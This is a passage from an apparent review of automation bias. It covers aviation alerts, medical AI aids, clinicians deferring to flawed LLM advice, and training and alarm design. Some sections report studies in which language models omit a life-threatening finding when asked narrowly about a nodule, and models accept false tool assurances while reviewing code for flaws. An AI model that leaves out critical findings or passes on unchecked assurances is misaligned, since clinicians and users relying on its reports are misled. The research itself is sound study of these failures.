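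The instructor probably expected the jet to be heading for runway 1, on the helicopter's right. This was reasonable before the controller spoke, because only 5–7% of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33 in the previous year. The crew then heard the controller say "runway three three", which should have overridden that belief, because aircraft landing there cross the helicopter route from the other side. But the instructor had to work that out while coaching the pilot through gusty wind, and the missing word would have made it much easier.

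Several systems could have alerted the people involved.

| Alert | For whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert in the tower | Controller | Sounded 26 seconds before the collision |
| Traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") | Jet crew | Sounded 19 seconds before |
| Resolution advisory, an instruction on how to avoid the other aircraft | Jet crew | The system does not give these so close to the ground |
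| Traffic alert on a tablet | Helicopter crew | Possible 48 seconds before, but crews seldom watched the tablets on these routes and could not hear them through their helmets |
| Built-in traffic alerting | Helicopter crew | The helicopter had none |
| Spoken safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and an instruction | Both crews | The controller gave none |

A receiver for the position data that aircraft broadcast could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB news release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

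The controller believed that the helicopter crew was watching the jet. A conflict alert was not clear evidence against this, because visual separation allows aircraft to pass close together and many conflict alerts around airports are unnecessary. He asked the crew whether they had the jet in sight and then told them to pass behind it. As he gave that instruction, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of it. The instructor replied that he had an aircraft in sight and again asked for visual separation, and the controller again approved.

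The controller could learn almost nothing from that reply about whether the crew had found the right aircraft. A crew watching the wrong lights would say yes as readily as a crew watching the right ones, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Asking the crew where they saw the jet would have been a better test. A safety alert would have been better still, because both crews would have learned where to look and what to do. The NTSB thought the controller's heavy workload made the question more likely, since asking it took less thought than issuing an alert. It cites Klein's work on how people under pressure find a workable response by matching a situation to past ones.

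Six seconds before the collision, the instructor told the pilot to come left and said he thought this was why the controller was asking. Moving left made sense if the controller was worried about aircraft approaching runway 1, but the jet was coming from the left.

The jet's crew could hear the controller but not the helicopter's crew. One second before the jet's traffic advisory sounded, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight, and seconds later he approved visual separation. If the jet's pilots recognised their own aircraft in these calls, they had reason to think that the helicopter's crew had seen them and would keep clear. Their airline instructed pilots in its manual to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre on an advisory alone, and both pilots were busy lining up with the runway. They never discussed the calls or the advisory, so the calls may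 have reassured them or gone unnoticed. They pulled the nose up about one second before impact.

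## AI diagnostic aids and other machine-learned advice

The alerts in the Helios, Air France and Washington accidents followed rules that engineers wrote, so investigators could look up the rule to explain why an alert sounded or stayed silent. Many newer aids, especially in medicine, have no written rule. Developers take a large set of labelled examples, such as mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without a known cancer, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model may be more accurate than any rule an engineer could write, but nobody has a list of the cases it will get wrong.

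### Blind spots without a list

Developers find a trained model's blind spots mainly by testing it on cases unlike those it learned from, whereas the tank alarm's blind spot was easy to describe once someone knew where the sensor sat. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists used a fracture aid on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 cases, five or more radiologists disagreed with the aid, and they were right in 76 of them. The aid had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76. This count leaves out any errors that the radiologists shared with the aid.

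The aid also made the radiologists agree with one another more, raising their agreement per examination from 0.52 to 0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. When two readers use the same aid, its errors can mislead both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between readers working independently, though hospitals often treat agreement between two readers as reassurance.

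Changing the referral threshold may not help with unusual cases. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examined a system that sends suspicious eye images to a specialist and clears the rest without human review. Several of the macular degeneration cases it missed had atypical or overlapping features. A more cautious threshold caught some of the missed diabetic eye disease with little extra work. For macular degeneration, it caught few of the missed cases, and specialists had to review many more images. The model probably scored the atypical images much like healthy ones, so no practical threshold would have separated them.

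Unlike the tank alarm, a trained model can also give reasons and a confidence level. A confidence level of 90% is useful only if the model is right in about 90% of such cases, and that may not hold for patients unlike those in its training data. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

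### Cancers that the aid left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) believed their paper, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, was the first to report automation bias in radiology. They studied ImageChecker, which marked suspicious areas on a mammogram before a film reader decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. In an earlier evaluation, the aid marked about 90% of cancers but placed about two marks on each case, so most marks were false.

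In a British trial, 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the aid, and their average accuracy did not change significantly. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the aid had missed. To study such cases, Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 of the readers a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and the aid had marked only 10 of those correctly. The readers did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the aid.

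| Cases | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the first. The group with the aid recalled fewer women in every row, so its members may have been stricter in general. On the normal-curve scale used for d′, they were stricter by about 0.3 to 0.4 in four of the rows and by 0.7 for the unmarked cancers. If they had been stricter by only 0.3 to 0.4 on the unmarked cancers too, they would have recalled about 33% of them, so general strictness could account for only about half of the drop from 46% to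 21%.

After six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, the researchers also judged six of the 30 to be probably undetectable on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations, the first corresponding to complacency and the second to automation bias. Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly. Or they may have found something ambiguous and dismissed it because it was unmarked, although the aid's purpose was to help readers find abnormalities, not evaluate them.

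Both habits had some justification. In the earlier trial, the aid typically left one or two cancers unmarked in a set of 20, and six to eleven normal cases unmarked in a set of 40. The absence of a mark therefore cut the odds of cancer to roughly a third. The new set contained many more missed cancers, and the researchers deliberately did not tell the readers. Four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

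Later laboratory work supports both explanations. *The message matters* reports that people miss more cancers when an aid fails to mark them than when they have no aid, and that wrong marks lead them to recall more healthy women. In one experiment from *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people shown a wrong mark were more likely to find a cancer and call it benign. The same laboratory has found this effect in some experiments but not in others, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that marks affect where people look.

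The original trial found no average effect, but the aid may have helped some decisions and hindered others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial's data using a statistical model that accounted for how hard each cancer was to detect and how well each reader could tell cancers from normal cases. For 44 readers and 45 relatively easy cancers, the aid raised the share recalled by 1.6 percentage points (about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980). For the six most discriminating readers and the 15 hard cancers, it lowered the share by 14.5 points (about 13 fewer out of 90).

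The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers separated easy from hard cancers, and better from weaker readers, after seeing the results. Readers chosen for doing best without the aid also tend to do a little worse the next time by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence here, but six readers are too few to settle the question.

### Better averages and new errors

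Newer aids have a larger average benefit. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2026 study of a test in which the patient swallows a small camera, found that readers of the images detected 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with an AI aid and 86.4% without it. But with the aid, they recorded no lesion that it had not already flagged. They missed few lesions because the aid flagged nearly all of them. If it had been unable to recognise some type of lesion, the readers would probably have missed those lesions too.

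Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured new errors more directly. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

The aid was a real detection model, trained on one breast cancer dataset and applied to images from that dataset and two others, including one of bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Even so, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

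The estimate can affect care because one common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 560 estimates made with the aid, experts switched to the aid's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these switches and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all estimates. Estimates improved on average because most moved closer to the truth, but slightly more of the switches were harmful than helpful.

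The 7% figure is a share of all estimates, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. But the figure may also overstate the AI's influence, because no group estimated twice without the aid, and experts often change their minds unprompted. In the mammography trial, readers changed their decision on about 28% of cases between the two readings. Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency that happened to agree with the AI.

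The study also looked for anchoring, which is giving too much weight to one piece of information, typically the first, when making an estimate. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' earlier judgement had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the line. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points under time pressure.

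Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so a weight of 0.44 is not in itself a bias. Better evidence of bias is that the experts also moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, though by less. More experienced experts moved less. Those who felt more confident while using the aid moved more, so their confidence was a poor sign of independent judgement.

Experience protected readers to different degrees in other studies. The clearest experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes is by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

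| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such ratings per condition, so this does not show that experts are unaffected by false AI marks.

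Clinicians can interpret an image correctly and still follow wrong AI advice about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. When they graded a case correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. They gave a wrong grade but chose the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

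Doctors are sometimes skeptical of machine advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI. The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% versus 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

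### Wrong advice in fluent prose

Large language models can generate arguments for a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of what happens when those arguments are wrong. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

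In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given sound advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice in three cases. It does not show that the physicians would have done better alone. In a 2026 trial with a similar method, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing physicians how accurate the advice was likely to be raised their scores by 7.6 points.

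In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with an assistant that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

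How the physicians rated the sources had a strong bearing on what they did.

| Physician's view of the sources | Assistant right, physician wrong at first | Assistant wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | Switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases |
| None supports it | Switched to the right answer in 17 of 50 cases | Kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases |

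A source that seemed to support the assistant's answer was modest evidence that the answer was right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and by their majority view, such a source was about 1.9 times as likely when the assistant was right as when it was wrong. A lack of support was stronger evidence, cutting the odds that the assistant was right to about a quarter of what they had been.

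By this standard, the physicians' deference was partly sensible. When a source seemed supportive and only one of the two was right, the assistant was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so always switching would have been correct in 84% of these cases. The physicians' actual switches corrected 93 wrong answers and replaced 15 right answers with wrong ones. When no source seemed supportive, the assistant was still right in two cases out of three, but the physicians seldom switched, so they relied on it too little.

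The experiment did not vary the sources at random, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Physicians who already favoured the assistant's answer may have judged its sources more generously, much as people in the brand experiments interpreted new information in favour of the brand they preferred. Other research also suggests that giving people reasons does not protect them from bad advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses shown to them, even though the explanations contained errors.

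Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer and more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a computer classifier could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had used the chatbot from the notes of those who had not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The trial included no planted errors, so it does not show how physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

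The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes from what it calls early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias and weaken critical thinking. "Early" is a fair description, because the experiments show that clinicians follow wrong advice but give little indication of how often this happens with a deployed system. The researchers planted errors in 30% to 50% of cases.

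### Findings that a model leaves out

An AI aid can also mislead by reporting accurately on one thing and omitting another. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology descriptions, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure, and gave each one to four language models with three instructions. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two OpenAI models reported the life-threatening finding in 8% and 9% of cases, and two Anthropic models did so in 48% and 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the other finding.

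Shin then tested three larger models on 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when asked about the nodule, although only nine pairs of answers were usable for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted it nearly every time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, even when the instruction forbade it. The gap therefore depended more on the model's family than on its size. These figures are from June 2026 and may not apply to later models.

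Shin compares this with the radiologists who overlooked a gorilla in a lung scan. An experiment he cites may be the closer human parallel, because in both cases the question narrowed the answer. In that experiment, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye after being asked to rule out a melanoma.

The causes probably differ. A person has limited attention and may never notice the unexpected object, so asking again afterwards does not help them recall it. The models could report the finding from the same text as soon as the instruction changed. An obvious objection is that they were only following instructions, particularly when told to report nothing else. Shin replies that the gorilla experiments also relied on an instruction. That reply is stronger for the request for a work-up, which did not forbid anything, than for the request to report nothing else.

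Whatever the cause, the omission changes what a clinician can infer when a model doesn't mention a finding. If a model asked about a nodule leaves out a collapsed lung 92% of the time when there is one, and always when there is none, the likelihood ratio of the omission is 0.92, which is almost no evidence that the lung is sound. A clinician who has seen the same model give complete reports may still take the omission as strong evidence.

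Human review may not catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions planted in clinical notes, about the same share as they caught of plain errors. Models used as reviewers did no better, and the best versions in the paper's own tests caught 25% to 37% of omissions in a different set of notes. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found about half.

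Shin had more success with a second model that received the original description, the narrow report and an open request to flag anything critical. This model identified the missing finding in all 24 cases. It also raised an alert in 3 of 24 cases with no such finding, although none of those alerts included a made-up emergency. If 1 scan in 100 showed a hidden danger, only about 1 in 13 of the model's alerts would be for a real one, so the model could cause a false-alarm problem.

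### Models that accept a tool's all-clear

AI models increasingly use automated tools themselves, which puts them in the operator's position. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied language models that check code for security flaws using notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The functions came in pairs, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false warnings that an existing check was missing. The model also had the code and could test every claim against it.

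The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False warnings about repaired functions did not lower its accuracy on them, which rose from 67% to 79%. Its answers disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao then registered a prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points, and false warnings did so in none.

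The answers suggest that a warning about a missing check leads the model to look for the check and find it, while an assurance that the check is present gives it no reason to look. Part of the difference could be that a missing check is harder to confirm than a present one. But when Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings, so it could usually detect both.

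Most of the models checked the report of trouble and accepted the reassurance. In this they resemble the readers who missed unmarked cancers, since in both cases an all-clear ended the search. They differ from the people in Skitka's scenarios, who tended to act on whichever source reported trouble. They also differ from the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, who came to distrust an aid that warned too often. The models judged each function in a separate session, so earlier false alarms could not affect later judgments. A system that remembers earlier sessions might behave more like the students.

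Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Presenting the assurances as claims still to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first set of functions, but the gain was much smaller and not significant in a fresh set. It worked better to have the model check each claim in a separate step and then show it which ones the code contradicted. Liu and Gao tested this method on 300 new pairs, in a test they had specified in advance. It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy when the assurances were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain could be due to chance.

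## Training, instruction and accountability

Telling a language model to treat a tool's assurances as unverified claims did not reliably help it, and instructions to people have had similarly mixed results. Organisations can also let operators practise with a system that fails, teach them to divide their attention better, or hold them accountable for the results. The evidence is strongest for practice with failures, but it comes from small groups of students.

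### Explaining the problem

Skitka tested the effects of instruction on 144 students, 48 of whom did the tracking and gauge task alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other watched the same displays and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. As in the experiment with 80 students, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong prompts, and everyone knew that only the gauges and map were always right.

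| What the training added | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid's prompts | 3.84 |
| Students must check every prompt | 3.31 |
| Students must check every prompt, and why people make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Skitka reports that the group that learned about the two kinds of error did better than both of the others. The gap of 1.25 from the first group is fairly secure, but the gap of 0.72 from the "must check" group could be due to chance, because the spread of the scores implies a standard error of about 0.48. Even the best group followed 43% of the wrong prompts.

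For half of the students, the aid added the word "Verify" to each prompt, which made no difference. The word appeared with right and wrong prompts alike, so it could not help a student decide which to doubt. The physicians had more information to judge by when they could see how accurate a chatbot's advice was likely to be, and they did better.

Two-person crews did not do significantly better than students working alone either. On average, students missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two students had each missed events at that rate independently, both would have missed only about 10% of them, so the second student probably added little independent monitoring. The arithmetic may have been too distracting, or each student may have left the watching to the other. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as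 people working alone.

None of the training reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that a wrong prompt can remind students of the lesson, but when an event occurs without a prompt, nothing reminds them.

In a parallel study by NASA's Ames Research Center, the training had no effect on either kind of error among two-person crews of professional pilots. Simulator studies of professional crews are usually small, so this one may have missed a modest benefit. Pilots also already know that automation can fail, so they may learn less from a briefing. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both studies are consistent with that conclusion as it applies to instructions, since Skitka's training reduced one kind of error in students but did not eliminate it.

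People with much more knowledge than these students also relied too heavily on automation despite knowing about the problem. Physicians in Pakistan who had trained to question AI still scored lower when its advice was flawed. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried the company's Autopilot in 2016. He wrote that he grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use.

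### Practising with a system that fails

Extra practice alone does not eliminate complacency. Manzey and colleagues propose that this is because experience with an aid drives two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust and makes checking seem less necessary. If the operator then checks less and nothing goes wrong, the decision seems justified. In the second, a failure lowers trust and makes checking seem more necessary, and this effect is much stronger. Practice with an aid that always works therefore triggers only the first loop.

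The second experiment with the simulated life-support system tested the effect of an early failure of the diagnostic aid. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. The trust of those who had seen the failure took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly for the full two hours.

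To catch a missed alarm, an operator has to check the readings when the aid has reported nothing, which is different from checking a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who encountered wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned about them, but they did not check the readings any more often when the aid gave no alarm.

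Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the reverse with 23 students in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They told all the students that the aid could fail. For about half, it also missed two of the ten faults during practice. The experimenters had every student write down each fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done, so that nobody could overlook a miss. In the test, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

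| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 8 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 2 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

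Practice with missed alarms made students much better at catching the first silent failure, but no better at questioning a diagnosis. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few students, but a gap as large as the one at the first silent failure would rarely arise by chance.

The students seem to have learned about each function of the aid separately. That is sensible if the functions are separate, since an alarm that misses faults may still correctly diagnose the ones it catches. It also means that a course covering only one kind of failure does not prepare students for the other. The effect was worse in another experiment, where people who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis when tested a week later. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had also learned from the wrong kind of failure, one in which the alarm usually sounded.

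Results on the second missed fault show that students who had only been warned could learn the same lesson from the first. In a real plant, the first silent failure may cause an accident, or it may never happen. At the tank alarm's rates, an operator who works 220 shifts a year would experience a missed overheating about once in 90 years. Operators therefore need a simulator to get this experience.

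A simulator that does so has to exaggerate how often the alarm fails, and an operator might come away checking too much. For the tank, this would do little harm. Suppose practice convinces the operator that the alarm misses 20% of overheatings instead of 5%. The best interval between looks at the gauge is inversely proportional to the square root of the miss rate, so the operator would look every 38 minutes instead of every 76. The combined loss from looking and from unseen overheating would be 25% above the minimum. For an operator who had seen the alarm work for years and looked only once a shift, the loss would be more than three times the minimum.

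### Dividing attention

Operators who know that a system can fail may still be too absorbed in their other work to check it. In **variable-priority training**, the trainer changes which task matters most from one practice session to the next, so that trainees learn to shift their effort deliberately. Experiments since the late 1980s suggest that this helps people share attention between tasks.

Training people to treat the gauges as the main task in some sessions suits the problem in the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people missed many malfunctions only when they also had tracking and fuel tasks to do. It at least gives them practice in briefly leaving the tracking task. But sharing attention better between tasks does not guarantee better detection of rare failures, because the effect of a trainer's instruction to prioritise the gauges wears off after training, while the tracking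 task still needs attention. Nor would the training obviously help the students who opened the right readings but did not take them in.

### Answering for the result

Research on judgement has found that people who expect to justify their decisions to others think more carefully and are less prone to some biases. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick applied this to automation in 2000 and found that students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Accountability for speed, however, gives an operator a reason to accept the machine's advice at once.

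*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared among students held accountable. An aid that is right only 60% of the time is probably worse than no aid, so the accountable students may have learned to ignore it.

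Imposing accountability on professionals had less effect. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues included it in the simulator study in which every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message, and it did not significantly change the pilots' performance. When the researchers later grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt more accountable had checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same for parallel groups of students and pilots, and adds that those who felt accountable made fewer errors.

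These comparisons cannot show that feeling responsible made people check more. Careful people may both check more and feel more responsible, and pilots who have just checked everything may be more willing to claim responsibility afterwards. Holding pilots accountable in an experiment also adds little, because they already answer for their passengers' lives and their own licences. Wilkins notes in a thesis that there is little research on accountability between people and machines.

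The evidence from drivers is less controlled. Kahn and colleagues point out that Americans generally hold the driver responsible for a crash, even with driver assistance switched on. The drivers in the two BlueCruise crashes had this responsibility but did not watch the road. Because crashes are rare, penalties for them give drivers little feedback on the many trips when looking away does no harm.

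### Monitoring training for pilots

Airlines have tried longer than most industries to teach monitoring. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the FAA, traces concern about poor monitoring to at least 1994. That year, a review by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found poor monitoring in half of 24 accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. FAA reports raised the same concern in 1996 and 2013. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) called effective monitoring potentially "the last line of defense".

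In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on approach to Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. The crew had not noticed the airspeed falling towards the low-speed marker on their displays. The NTSB said that the airline's procedures did not encourage active monitoring and that the crash showed a continuing need for specific training in it. Sumwalt (2013), an NTSB member, said that whatever the industry had done so far "hasn't had widespread effects on improving monitoring".

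Much of the official advice tells pilots what to achieve without explaining how. The FAA says that the pilot flying should stay engaged even when the autopilot is on. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has advised pilots to monitor the instruments just as they would when flying by hand. This requires sustained watching, which Bainbridge thought humanly impossible. After reviewing the guidance and holding focus groups with 12 aviation professionals, Sarter concluded that the guidance was broad and that large gaps remained in knowledge of effective scanning by individual pilots and crews.

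NASA researchers have tried to supply the missing method. *Cognitive Engineering in Training* identifies monitoring skills that pilots pick up from experience but not from their courses, and describes a learning environment designed to teach them. A tutorial by Billman et al. (2025) presents monitoring as forming an expectation and testing it. Pilots learn what to ask about the flight path and the aircraft's energy at a given point, and what to tell each other. Answering a specific question should be easier than searching for anything wrong, just as it was easier for the people who searched a display to find one shoe than any animal. The question also gives pilots a reason to look even without an alert.

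Few people have measured whether any of this works. *Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots* (Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet, 2014) described research on monitoring training as nearly nonexistent and tested an inexpensive online course for helicopter crews. The evaluation used video of crews flying instrument approaches in a simulator, and found gains in pilots' opinions of the course, their knowledge and their behavior. The researchers also recorded the outcomes of critical moments in the flights, but did not list better outcomes among the gains.

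Airlines are beginning to use eye tracking in simulators so that instructors can see where trainees are looking. This helps in teaching instrument scanning, because pilots may not notice that they have stopped looking at the airspeed. But Mumaw, a human factors researcher who works with NASA, cautions that gaze measures have limits as evidence of attention and awareness. The students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis would have scored well on such a measure. A better test would add an unexpected failure and record whether the trainee catches it, as Bahner and colleagues did.

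Surprise is hard to include in a scheduled exercise. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed, the situation in which the crew of Air France 447 lost control. A pilot who knows that the session covers unreliable airspeed practises the response but does not have to work out what is happening. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the instrument failure that triggered MCAS, a system that repeatedly pushed the nose down, also set off other alarms and false readings. The pilots were already diagnosing several problems when the nose-down movements began, so the fault did not resemble the single runaway-trim failure in their checklists.

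Instructors also have to avoid teaching pilots to distrust every warning. If the simulator produces false stall warnings as often as true ones, a pilot may learn to hesitate over a warning that is almost always worth obeying. Kahn and colleagues describe the same risk in air defence. They treat a harmful mistake involving the US Navy's Aegis system as a case of bias against the automation. The Navy had trained Aegis crews to favour their own judgement, unlike the Army with Patriot.

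The published experiments with failing aids followed people for two hours to a week. Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly, so a benefit lasting months would be enough for them if each session included an unannounced failure. Most drivers with automated steering get no such training. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to make Autopilot harder to misuse, it changed the software remotely and added a written summary that owners could skip. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users. A written test would mostly check knowledge, which did little for Skitka's students when an automated aid missed an event. A simulator drive in which the car fails to react to a stopped vehicle ahead would be closer to the training that worked in the laboratory.

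## Designing warnings and displays

Most drivers and many clinicians never practise with a failing system, but a change to a warning or display reaches everyone who uses it. Each design addresses a particular failure. For example, reducing false alarms does not help when the sensor cannot detect a hazard, and showing raw data does not help an operator who has no time to read them.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

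An ordinary alarm either sounds or stays silent, so a reading just above the threshold produces the same signal as one far above it. A **likelihood alarm** has several thresholds on the same sensor and a different signal for each range of readings. In a typical three-stage alarm, green means normal, yellow means that there may be a hazard and red means that there probably is one. The operator learns more about what the sensor measured, although the sensor is no more sensitive.

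In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested three alarm systems on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, using only the alarm, while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. All three alarms had a d′ of 1.7 and the same lowest threshold, so each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

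| Alarm | Signal | Alerts | Share correct | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
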